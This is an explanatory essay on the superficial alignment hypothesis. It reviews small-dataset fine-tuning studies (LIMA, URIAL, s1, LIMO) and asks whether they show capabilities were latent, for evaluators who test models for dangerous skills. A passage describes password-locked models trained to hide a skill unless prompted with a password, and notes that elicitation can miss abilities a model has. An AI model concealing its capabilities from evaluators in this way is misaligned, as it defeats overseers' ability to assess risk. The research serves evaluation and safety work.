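# The superficial alignment hypothesis and small-dataset fine-tuning as evidence of latent capability

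## The hypothesis and the inference drawn from it

The superficial alignment hypothesis (SAH) holds that a large language model gets nearly all of its knowledge and skill from the first and largest stage of training, and that later stages mainly teach it what form its answers should take. The best-known support is that a thousand or so well-chosen training examples can turn the model produced by the first stage into a good assistant. Some researchers go further and treat the small number of examples as a test, reasoning that if so few brought out a skill, the model must already have had it. The hypothesis doesn't justify this inference, which needs a separate argument.

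### How a language model gets its training

The first stage is pretraining. The model predicts each token in trillions of words of text from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Predicting such varied text requires a lot of knowledge of grammar, facts and methods, which the weights come to encode. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

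Base models continue text, which is not the same as answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Both models had the fact, but Tülu 3 405B, which has also had post-training, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, in two sentences.

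All training after pretraining is post-training, and a model that has already had enough of it to follow instructions is an instruct model. The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts, pair each with a response they would like to see, and train the model to reproduce the responses by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

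Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its paired response, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives $y$ in response to $x$. Lambert describes SFT as the stage that teaches formatting and prepares the model to follow instructions. Developers usually add preference fine-tuning, which uses people's choices between alternative responses, and reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for answers that a program verifies as correct.

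Pretraining normally takes most of the computation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, a 2025 paper on regulating AI by computing power, compares pretraining with fine-tuning across a set of models. In every case, fine-tuning took less than a tenth as much computation as pretraining. The RL that leading developers now run can take considerably more than that.

### What Zhou and colleagues claimed

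*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) gave the hypothesis its name and its usual wording. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. Alignment here means post-training that makes a model useful to its users, whereas in AI safety the word usually concerns an AI system's goals. A "subdistribution of formats" is a subset of the kinds of text a base model might produce, which include forum threads, exam papers, lists of links and helpful replies. Post-training picks out the helpful replies.

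Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment is largely about learning style, developers should be able to tune a base model well enough with "a rather small set of examples". They tuned one on 1,000 examples, and people often judged it as good as the commercial assistants of the day.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out that the hypothesis does not define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". Supporters have therefore cited different things as evidence: fine-tuning on few examples, fine-tuning that changes few weights, and prompts that make a base model behave like an assistant with no training at all. Critics have read the hypothesis as a prediction that performance stops improving after very little post-training, and they consider it incomplete wherever performance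 keeps improving. To give supporters and critics a shared definition, Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer a formal version based on the length of the shortest program that does a task.

### Three claims that often travel together

Much of the confusion comes from treating three claims as one, though each could be true while the others were false.

The claim that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining can be tested without any fine-tuning. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) describes base models working on agentic tasks (multi-step jobs, such as using software to reach a goal) with only light supporting code. Given enough attempts, they often solved more of the tasks than their post-trained versions did, so post-training there seems mainly to have changed how reliably a model succeeds. The paper discusses this result alongside what Lambert calls the elicitation theory of post-training,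 in which the base model determines most of the final model's potential and "post-training's job is to cultivate all of it". Lambert allows that the theory may suit light training recipes better than compute-heavy RL. Even if the theory is right, it covers most of a model's abilities, not all of them. An evaluator usually wants to know about one particular skill, which could be among the exceptions allowed by the words "almost entirely" in the hypothesis.

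The claim about style is that a model can learn to respond like an assistant from few examples. This is to be expected, because Zhou and colleagues varied the subjects of their prompts but kept the style of the responses uniform, so all thousand examples taught the same tone and perhaps only one or two covered any given subject. But a model that learns style quickly could also learn other things quickly.

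The remaining claim is that if a few examples are enough to bring out a skill, the model already had it. This is the only one of the claims that infers a latent capability from the number of examples. A latent capability is a skill that a model's weights already support but its ordinary outputs do not show. Zhou and colleagues drew this inference when 30 sample dialogues greatly improved their model's conversation, writing that the jump "reinforces the hypothesis that such capabilities are learned during pretraining". In the Stanford dissertation *Continually self-improving AI*, Yang (2026) draws the same inference about reasoning, arguing that it must already have been in the weights because 1,000 examples were enough to bring it out.

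### The inference written out

The corollary runs from latency to few examples:

1. If a skill is already in the base model, a small set of examples will bring it out.

The example-count cutoff, the rule that a skill counts as latent if fewer than some number of examples brings it out, runs the other way:

2. A small set of examples brought the skill out.
3. Therefore the skill was already in the base model.

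Statement 3 does not follow from 1 and 2. Something has to rule out the other way of getting from no skill to skill, which is that the examples taught it. So the argument needs a further premise:

4. A small set of examples cannot give a model a skill it lacked.

Premises 2 and 4 together imply the conclusion, so the corollary is not needed. Someone could accept either the SAH or the cutoff without the other. The corollary does support the reverse inference, that if a small set of examples fails to bring out a skill, the model lacked it. But this inference is unreliable in practice. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, note that fine-tuning can fail to bring out an ability the model has, for instance because the model does not generalise from the examples.

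Premise 4 is false as a universal statement. If a base model has never seen the combination of a particular safe, fine-tuning it repeatedly on one example that gives the combination will soon make it produce the number on request, but the number was not latent in the base model. The premise is more plausible for broad skills such as proving theorems or holding a conversation, because a thousand examples cover only a tiny part of what those skills involve.

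Most people who use the inference would presumably settle for probability instead of proof. In that form it is an application of Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{latent} \mid \text{gain})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{gain})} = \frac{P(\text{latent})}{P(\text{absent})} \times \frac{P(\text{gain} \mid \text{latent})}{P(\text{gain} \mid \text{absent})}$$

"Gain" means that the small set of examples produced the skill. The corollary concerns only the numerator of the last fraction, the chance of a gain when the skill is latent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this chance is 90% and that latency and absence started out equally likely. If the same examples would teach the skill to a model without it 5% of the time, a gain makes latency 18 times as likely as absence. If they would do so 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5, and the evaluator has learned almost nothing from the experiment. The strength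 of the evidence therefore depends on the denominator, the chance of a gain when the skill is absent, and reporting that a model needed only 1,000 examples does not supply that chance.

The content of the examples fills it in, at least partly. The SFT formula above does not specify where the responses come from. A person may have written them, a search program may have found them, or a much stronger model may have generated them. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, conclude that a gain after SFT cannot by itself show whether training made an existing behaviour more frequent or brought a new one within reach. They argue that SFT on rich enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own.

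### Why evaluators want a limit

The question matters most to people who test models for dangerous skills. They use elicitation, which is any procedure meant to bring out a skill the model already has, from careful prompting to light fine-tuning. They need it because a model with a latent skill can score the same as a model without the skill when an evaluator simply asks, even though the two are not equally safe. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with limited resources may be able to surface a latent capability with little data and computation, whereas teaching a new one takes more resources, in a more predictable amount.

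Elicitation can also supply the capability it is meant to reveal. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, one that does not itself provide the capability. For translating single French words into English, they count a request to imitate a professional translator as reasonable, but not a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary. Fine-tuning raises the same problem, but the problem is harder to detect there because a thousand training examples may either elicit a capability, like the request, or provide it, like the dictionary.

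*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concedes that there is no clear limit on how much elicitation to do, because there is always some way to improve a model's performance further. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give the underlying reason, which is that fine-tuning a model differs only in degree from training a new model that starts from the old one's weights. If any amount of fine-tuning counted as elicitation, a network with random weights would "have" the ability to translate French, because enough training would produce it. Nearly every sufficiently large network would have nearly every skill in the same sense, and a capability claim would no longer distinguish one model from another.

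So evaluators need some limit on fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin focus on computation, and treat success after fine-tuning that uses very little of it as indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. A limit on the number of examples is even easier to apply, and is one of several rules researchers have proposed.

In Google DeepMind's paper, the limit is meant to make an evaluation reflect about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether a thousand publicly available examples elicit a dangerous skill or teach it, because the bad actor ends up with the skill either way. It does matter a great deal whether writing the examples took an expert the bad actor doesn't have. The number of examples may be a decent measure of how easily someone could obtain a skill but a poor measure of whether the model already had it.

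### The pianist and the beginner

Suppose a concert pianist has never seen an unusual notation for keyboard music. A teacher goes through ten lines of it, explaining which key and duration each symbol stands for, and the pianist can then play from the page. The same teacher gives ten lessons to a beginner who has never touched a piano, showing which finger goes where, bar by bar, until the beginner can play one short piece.

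Ten examples were enough for both the pianist and the beginner to learn the piece. Someone who hears them play only that piece might not be able to tell which of them could already play the piano. But if both try a different piece in the new notation, the pianist can play it and the beginner can't. The pianist already knew how to play and needed only a key to the symbols, while the beginner learned only what the lessons contained.

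A violinist is harder to classify. Ten piano lessons would take a good violinist further than the beginner, because the violinist can already read music and keep time, and some of what the violinist learned would carry over to a second piece. The violinist would need few lessons because they were already close to the skill, but it would be odd to say that they could play the piano all along. A base model pretrained on a great deal of mathematics may be similarly close to producing long chains of reasoning, and the number of fine-tuning examples alone would not distinguish it from a model that, like the pianist, already had the skill.

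The teacher also matters. Ten lessons from a teacher who chooses the right exercises can teach a beginner more than fifty careless ones, and that difference comes from the lessons.

### What would count for and against it

The strongest support would come from models whose abilities are known in advance. Greenblatt and colleagues built some by training models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. If a small set of examples restores the skill in such a model but does little for a similar model that never had it, the examples are eliciting a skill the first model already had. If both improve equally, premise 4 fails for that skill.

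If the base model already solves a problem in two attempts out of a hundred, and fine-tuning raises that to ninety, then fine-tuning has made an existing behaviour more frequent. Li and Liu warn against taking this reasoning too far. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of text, so saying that it could have produced an answer means little without a limit on the number of attempts. If the base model failed in thousands of attempts but succeeded regularly after training on a stronger model's worked solutions, that would suggest the training had taught it something new.

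If fine-tuning improves a model's performance on kinds of problem absent from the training set, and not just on near copies of the examples, that is another sign that the model already had the capability.

Very small interventions can also provide evidence of latent capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the performance gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one. So few weights seem unlikely to hold a new skill. Some of the gap may come from formatting, though, since a base model can lose marks on a question it answered correctly if it keeps writing after the answer.

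It would count against the inference if the results depended on which examples were used. If one set of a thousand examples works and another of the same size and format, drawn at random or from easier problems, does not, then part of the gain came from how the examples were chosen. Zhou and colleagues list the mental effort of constructing their examples as the main limitation of the approach.

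## Instruction tuning with a thousand examples or fewer

The claim that a thousand examples are enough goes back to a 2023 experiment in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. They named the result LIMA, for "less is more for alignment". Three quarters of the examples came from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They used no reinforcement learning or human preference data.

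Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA for 15 passes over its 1,000 examples. Developers usually decide when to stop training by checking how well a model predicts text it has not trained on, but LIMA's answers kept improving while its predictions of held-out Stack Exchange text got worse. Zhou and colleagues therefore used 50 prompts they had set aside to manually choose a version of the model from between the 5th and 10th passes.

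### LIMA against five other assistants

For the main test, each model gave one answer to each of 300 prompts. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer next to another model's and picked the better one, or marked neither as significantly better. One of the other models, Alpaca 65B, was LIMA's base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. The rest were commercial models as they stood in April 2023, namely OpenAI's DaVinci003 and GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

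| Rival | LIMA better | Neither significantly better | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The paper's abstract gives the GPT-4 result as 43%, which combines wins and ties. Excluding ties, LIMA won 24% of its comparisons with GPT-4 and 67% of those with Alpaca 65B. The pattern was much the same when GPT-4 was the judge.

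The Alpaca comparison is the most direct test of the number of examples, because both models started from the same weights, but their datasets differed in more than size. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, fine-tuned a 7B model on only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. In 71% of 425 judgements, people preferred its answers to those of a model trained on all 52,000. With GPT-4 as judge, it also beat a model trained on LIMA's examples by 46.3% to 28.3%. So a thousand examples can be enough to produce answers that judges prefer, and adding Alpaca's other 51,000 did more harm than good. LIMA's win over Alpaca 65B is therefore weak evidence of how it would have fared against a model trained on 52,000 good examples.

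Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated 25 excellent, and 6 failed to do what the prompt asked. For 43 of the 50 prompts, the training set contained something related in format, such as another request for advice or a letter. To see how the model performed without related training examples, they put together 20 prompts that had none, and 4 of those answers failed. The failure rate was slightly higher (20% against 12%), but with so few prompts the difference could easily be chance.

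### Thirty dialogues and six formats

LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no multi-turn conversations. The model could still hold a limited conversation and refer back to earlier messages, but in 6 out of 10 test conversations it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues, 10 they wrote themselves and 20 they adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained from the base model. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

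This is decent evidence of a latent capability, mainly because the model had already got through 27 of its 42 turns without failing before it was trained on the 30 dialogues. The new examples made an existing behaviour more frequent. Pretraining text is full of conversations, and training on the 1,000 single exchanges may even have pushed the model away from them. The test was small, though, and the researchers who ran the conversations also graded them.

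Zhou and colleagues describe a similar experiment in an appendix. LIMA was poor at keeping to a structure that the user specified, so they added six training examples with formatting requirements, such as a product page with three named sections. Before the addition, the model answered a request for a coffee-shop marketing plan under specific headings with a fluent plan under different headings. Afterwards it used the requested headings, even though none of the six examples was a marketing plan. The first model could already produce the content of a marketing plan but had not learned to take the headings from the prompt.

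### Sixteen times the data

The corollary of the SAH implies that adding more examples of the same kind should soon stop helping. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a 7B version of LLaMA, for which they found fine-tuning more stable with at least 2,000 examples. They fine-tuned it on sets of Stack Exchange examples, doubling the size each time, and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. The average grade levelled off even though the data grew up to 16-fold.

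The result is weaker than it looks. All the examples came from one website, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that variety in the prompts matters more than their number. The grading scale also has no criterion for correctness. Its top grade calls for headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and an insightful but badly organised answer gets a 5. The grades might therefore not have shown any gain in accuracy from the extra examples.

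### A prompt instead of training

To test whether the 1,000 examples taught LIMA its skills, one can try a base model with no fine-tuning at all. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first measured how much post-training changes a model. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

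The base model ranked the tuned model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Where the two disagreed more sharply, the tokens were mostly stylistic words, like "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or the beginnings of apologies and refusals. The facts in an answer usually came at positions where the models agreed. Disagreement was concentrated near the start of the answer, and the base model could write a fluent answer if given the opening words "Thank you for asking! The".

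High agreement between the two models does not prove that the difference between them is simple, because the base model could see everything the chat model had written up to that point. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a comparison with chess. A weak engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it could still be very hard to work out which of the remaining moves to change and how.

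Lin and colleagues then built a prompt, URIAL, to supply the missing assistant style. Its 1,011 tokens contain a general description of a helpful and harmless assistant, followed by three fixed questions with example answers. Each answer starts by engaging with the question, goes through numbered points and ends with a summary. GPT models graded the responses to 1,000 test instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety.

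Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with the URIAL prompt, compared with 4.47 for its chat version. Two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than with their developers' post-training, at 4.63 versus 4.44 for Mistral 7B and 4.74 versus 4.67 for Llama 2 70B. With examples in a plain style and no description of an assistant, Llama 2 7B reached only 3.18. Replacing the three examples with three others barely changed Mistral 7B's score.

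URIAL's prompt is a thousand tokens long and stays the same for every question, so it can't contain the answers to all the different questions. Whatever was right in the answers must have come from the base model, which makes URIAL better evidence than LIMA that knowledge comes from pretraining. This evidence doesn't cover every skill, though. Lin and colleagues found that the open models, with or without URIAL, lagged behind OpenAI's on coding and mathematics, and they say that fine-tuning may still be necessary for those tasks and for agents.

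A later experiment narrows the intervention to single words. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the base model Llama 3 70B writes most of each answer, and Llama 3 8B Instruct supplies one word wherever the base model gives even its most likely next token a low probability. The paper reports that these few words were enough to bring the base model into the narrow range of likely continuations typical of post-trained models. Because the instruct model is much smaller, its words are unlikely to have added much knowledge. But it has had full post-training and supplies words exactly where the base model is uncertain, so it could add some of its judgement as well as its style.

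### Training on examples that lack the skill

Hewitt and colleagues trained on data that lacked part or nearly all of the skill, so the examples could have taught much less of it.

"Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning" fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's responses alone, replacing each prompt with an empty string so that the model never saw which request a response answered. The resulting model was compared with one trained on LIMA's full pairs using AlpacaEval, in which another language model picks the better of two answers and the win rate is adjusted for length. A score of 50% would mean the two models were equally good. The base model won 2.4% of comparisons, and the model trained only on responses won 43.3%. For OLMo, another base model, the win rate rose from 4.7% to 43.7%.

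They propose that a base model already matches requests to responses but rarely produces either kind of text unprompted. To check this, they measured how often a model gives a higher probability to the right response for an instruction than to a good response to a different instruction. The Llama 2 base model did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 77.4%. Fine-tuning had not improved the matching, but it had changed how probable helpful responses were compared with everything else the model might write.

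Next they kept the instructions and narrowed the subject to a single task. Each of these models then faced the same general test against the LIMA-tuned model:

| Training data for Llama 2 7B | Examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% |
| Poems from their titles | 571 | 22.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% |
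| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% |

A model trained only to write poems gave a sensible prose account of how American states got their names. A model trained on mathematics also answered general questions, though it usually ended its answers with four hash marks and a number, as every answer in its training data does. The model trained on chess, however, responded to almost everything with a chess game, possibly because nearly all games open with one of a few moves and it had learned to start with one whatever the request.

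Finally, they wrote three rules by hand to adjust the base model's probabilities, without any training. The rules made the model steadily more likely to stop as an answer got longer, discouraged it from repeating tokens, and raised or lowered the probability of 15 words throughout. The adjusted model scored 24.4%, about as well as the best of the single-task models, and removing any one rule lowered the score by at least eight percentage points.

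These experiments support latency much more strongly than the size of LIMA's dataset does, because the examples would be very unlikely to produce the gain if the skill were absent. For example, a model could not learn to explain the names of American states from 571 poems. The skill is modest, however. Hewitt and colleagues regard a win rate above about 10% as the mark of a model that gives reasonable responses, and a model with a 24% win rate still loses about three times out of four to one trained on 1,030 ordinary examples.

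They also raise the possibility that developers had put instruction data into pretraining. They have no assurance that this didn't happen with Llama 2, but OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any, and OLMo behaved similarly. Even if both models had seen such data, the skill would still be latent, though finding it there would be less surprising.

### Where prompting falls short

URIAL's near-parity with post-trained models did not hold across a wider set of models and a different test. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench, where a judge scores a model's answers to a question and a follow-up on a scale of 1 to 10. Llama 3 70B averaged 6.40 with URIAL, while its instruct version averaged 8.74. GPT-4's base model, which OpenAI let the researchers use, averaged 6.50 with URIAL, while GPT-4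 itself averaged 8.99. On the follow-up questions alone, the GPT-4 base model with URIAL averaged 5.04 and GPT-4 averaged 9.03.

Part of that gap is easy to close. URIAL's three examples each contain a single exchange, and extending them to two exchanges raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the instruct version's 7.73. Adding more examples to the prompt did not make up the difference, because first-answer scores stopped rising after somewhere between 10 and 30 examples.

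They also found that some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues had always chosen the most probable token and penalized repetition. With those settings, Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first question with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. A repetition penalty does roughly the same job as one of Hewitt's three rules, and Zhou and colleagues used one when generating answers for LIMA's test. A base model under ordinary settings can therefore look less capable than it is, and an evaluator could mistake the effect of better settings for the effect of examples.

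The most useful comparison gives prompting and fine-tuning the same examples. Zhao and colleagues started with 3 examples and went up to 4,000 for fine-tuning. On Mistral 7B, the two methods performed almost equally well up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting did better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best score. On follow-up questions, fine-tuning was clearly better for both models, although none of the training examples contained a follow-up, and prompting eventually did worse than the base model.

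The later examples may elicit more existing capability or teach something new, but either way an evaluator who used only prompting would underestimate these models. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly accepts that LIMA and URIAL show superficial methods can produce an assistant to a certain degree, but treats how much of alignment is superficial as an open question.

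### What a preference judgement measures

The view that SFT mainly elicits skills from pretraining has lasted. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a dominant perspective and cites, among other evidence, the finding that about 1,000 examples are enough. But most of the results above come from people or models judging which answer is better, and their judgements depend on style as well as substance.

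Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, show that fine-tuning can earn a model high ratings from people without making it more capable. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers, who were not experts and evidently did not check the answers, rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of exam questions, facts from Wikipedia and programming, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. One answer about reinforcement learning had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but was completely wrong.

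This finding fits the SAH well, since tens of thousands of examples changed the model's style but not its knowledge. It also means that a model can come close to ChatGPT in people's preferences without gaining ChatGPT's skill. A large gain in preferences from a small dataset is therefore good evidence that the model has learned a style, but weak evidence that it has any particular skill, whether from pretraining or from the examples. Gudibande and colleagues did raise accuracy on the Wikipedia questions by training on about 6,000 questions and answers of the same kind, so the lack of improvement elsewhere doesn't mean that fine-tuning can never help.

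Judging a model only by preference can also hide a gain in capability. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on a dozen instruction datasets and tested each resulting model on benchmarks and by preference. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on volunteer-written conversations from the Open Assistant project to DaVinci003 in 58.1% of its judgements, but that model solved only 15.0% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 14.5% for the base model. The model trained on worked step-by-step solutions solved 40.0% of the problems but won only 6.0% of the judgements. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4's preferences correlated strongly with the number of different tokens in a model's answers.

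### The case against LIMA and the case for it

These problems could all affect LIMA's evaluation, because Zhou and colleagues reported no benchmark of knowledge, mathematics or coding. Critics made this omission their main complaint soon after the paper appeared. They also objected to the 43% figure, arguing that "neither response is significantly better" does not mean "equivalent". They pointed out that the developers of the commercial assistants had used reinforcement learning largely to make bad answers rarer, and that one answer per prompt can hardly measure how often bad answers occur.

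The safety results drew a separate objection. LIMA's training set included 13 examples of refusing or partly refusing a request, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The rival models were not tested on these prompts, so the 80% has no baseline. The people who built LIMA also chose most of the prompts, and builders tend to be poor at finding weaknesses in their own work.

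The test set as a whole had problems. Two groups of researchers wrote prompts, one for training and one for testing, and 230 of the 300 test prompts came from the second group. According to a footnote, there was "significant contact between the groups" beforehand, and their shared ideas are visible in the data. Real users would presumably have asked for things that neither group thought of. The researchers also chose the final model by hand, using 50 prompts from the group that wrote the training prompts. This favours a model whose answers the researchers like, and the crowd workers may well have liked the same things. These problems could account for a few percentage points in the results, but they would not make a bad model look good.

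Much can be said for Zhou and colleagues' study. Critics could discuss the contact between the groups, the hand-picked version and the full split between wins and ties only because the paper disclosed them. The crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time, which is respectable for a question of taste. Comparing a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with GPT-4, then the best model available, was a harsh test, and some of the competing models may have trained on millions of real users' prompts. Benchmarks also have faults, including wrong answers and questions that have leaked into training data. The SAH predicts that post-training will change little on a test of pure knowledge, so a flat score would not have counted against it.

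Later benchmark work gives Zhou and colleagues some support. In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on between 1,000 and 60,000 examples, and found that 1,000 to 6,000 were enough for good performance on standard benchmarks and in evaluations by a model acting as judge. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak answer from LIMA. This unreliability does not count against the SAH, since a model could get all its knowledge from pretraining and still mishandle one sensitive request in five.

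## Reasoning models trained on about a thousand examples

The evidence for LIMA came mostly from people choosing between two answers, and people can prefer a fluent wrong answer. In early 2025, two research teams tried a similar method on competition mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. Each fine-tuned a model on about a thousand worked solutions and reported a large improvement. Both concluded that the model could already reason and that the examples had only activated the ability.

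### What a reasoning trace does

A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token it writes, which limits how much it can do if it has to answer a hard problem immediately. Some models remove this limit by first writing a reasoning trace, a long step-by-step working of the problem. The model can use each intermediate result when it chooses later tokens, and it can recheck a step, correct it or switch to another method.

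For example, in one AIME24 problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 counters from a stack of n, Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The task is to count the positive values of n up to 2024 for which Bob can always win. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 traces worked through n = 1, 2 and 3, then listed the positions where the player to move loses as 0, 2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and so on. It noted that the gaps alternate between 2 and 3, inferred that the positions have the form 5m or 5m + 2, and counted 404 of the first kind and 405 of the second, for a total of 809. No single step is difficult, but a model could hardly produce 809 as its first token except by luck or memory.

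OpenAI popularised long reasoning traces with its o1 models in 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1. Both companies used large-scale RL, with millions of samples in DeepSeek's case. The two small-data studies examined whether so much training was necessary.

### A thousand traces from Gemini

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 questions, mostly mathematics with some science, and favoured hard ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights, on these examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Its score on AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

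They raised it further without more training, using a technique they call budget forcing. The model ends its reasoning by writing a special marker and then gives its answer. To shorten the reasoning, software inserts the marker early, and the model has to answer with what it has so far. To lengthen the reasoning, software blocks the marker when the model tries to write it and adds the word "Wait" instead, and the model continues. In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", drops a letter while spelling the word, and is about to stop at 2. After "Wait", it goes back to the question, spells the word in full and gets 3.

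Blocking the marker six times brought the AIME24 score to 56.7%, with traces averaging about 7,300 tokens. The gains had levelled off by then, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Blocking the marker twice without adding a word left the score at 50.0%, while also adding "Wait" gave 53.3%, a difference of one problem.

### 817 examples on the same student

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 mathematics problems with solutions by human experts and other models. They reported 57.1% on AIME24 and 94.8% on MATH500, which has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty. They also reported results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

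| Study | Model | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Before fine-tuning | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| | After 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| | With budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Ye and colleagues | Before fine-tuning | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
| | After 817 examples | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |

OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6% on AIME24 and 85.5% on MATH500, so both small-data models beat it on mathematics. It did better than they did on the science questions, scoring 73.3%.

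The GPQA result is the most interesting for the question of latent capability. LIMO's examples were all mathematics, yet the model's score on GPQA's biology, chemistry and physics questions rose by almost 19 points. The examples can't have taught it that much science. Most likely it already had the relevant facts and methods and learned to work through a question at greater length before answering. The transfer was uneven, though, and the score on Minerva, another benchmark outside the training set, rose by less than four points.

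### The case for activation

Muennighoff and colleagues say that pretraining on trillions of tokens exposes a model to a great deal of reasoning, so the ability is already there and their fine-tuning "just activates it". They compare this with the SAH. Ye and colleagues propose a more elaborate version of the claim, the LIMO hypothesis, that complex reasoning can emerge from a few demonstrations if the model took in enough domain knowledge during pretraining and the demonstrations show in detail how to use it.

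The formal statement of the LIMO hypothesis requires only that the *prerequisite knowledge* is latent, a condition that a violinist who has never touched a piano would meet for learning the piano. Elsewhere in the paper, Ye and colleagues make the much stronger claim that the reasoning capabilities themselves are latent. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because if a small dataset fails, a defender can say either that the model's knowledge was incomplete or that the demonstrations weren't good enough.

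Yang, a lead author of s1, went further in the 2026 dissertation, writing that no post-training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. This is true by definition in the usual sense of "elicit", and it leaves open whether post-training can create a capability.

A better argument for latent capability is that a grading model judged only 53.6% of the answers in s1's training set to be correct. Yang infers that fine-tuning taught patterns of reasoning rather than correct answers, and this seems right. If the gain had depended on learning new mathematical results from the examples, so many errors should have done more damage. But a trace with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound steps and show how to split a problem into cases, check a result and abandon a bad approach. The model might be learning these skills for the first time.

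The researchers' descriptions of their own work are also in some tension. Muennighoff and colleagues note that their model nearly matches its teacher on AIME24 (56.7% against Gemini's 60.0%), and take this as a sign that their "distillation procedure was likely effective". Distillation means training a student on a stronger model's outputs, usually to pass on an ability. In the same chapter as the claim about latency, Yang excludes distillation from an experiment on self-improvement because a stronger teacher would make improvement trivial. That experiment concerns pretraining, so the scale is very different, but in both cases a teacher's text can pass on ability.

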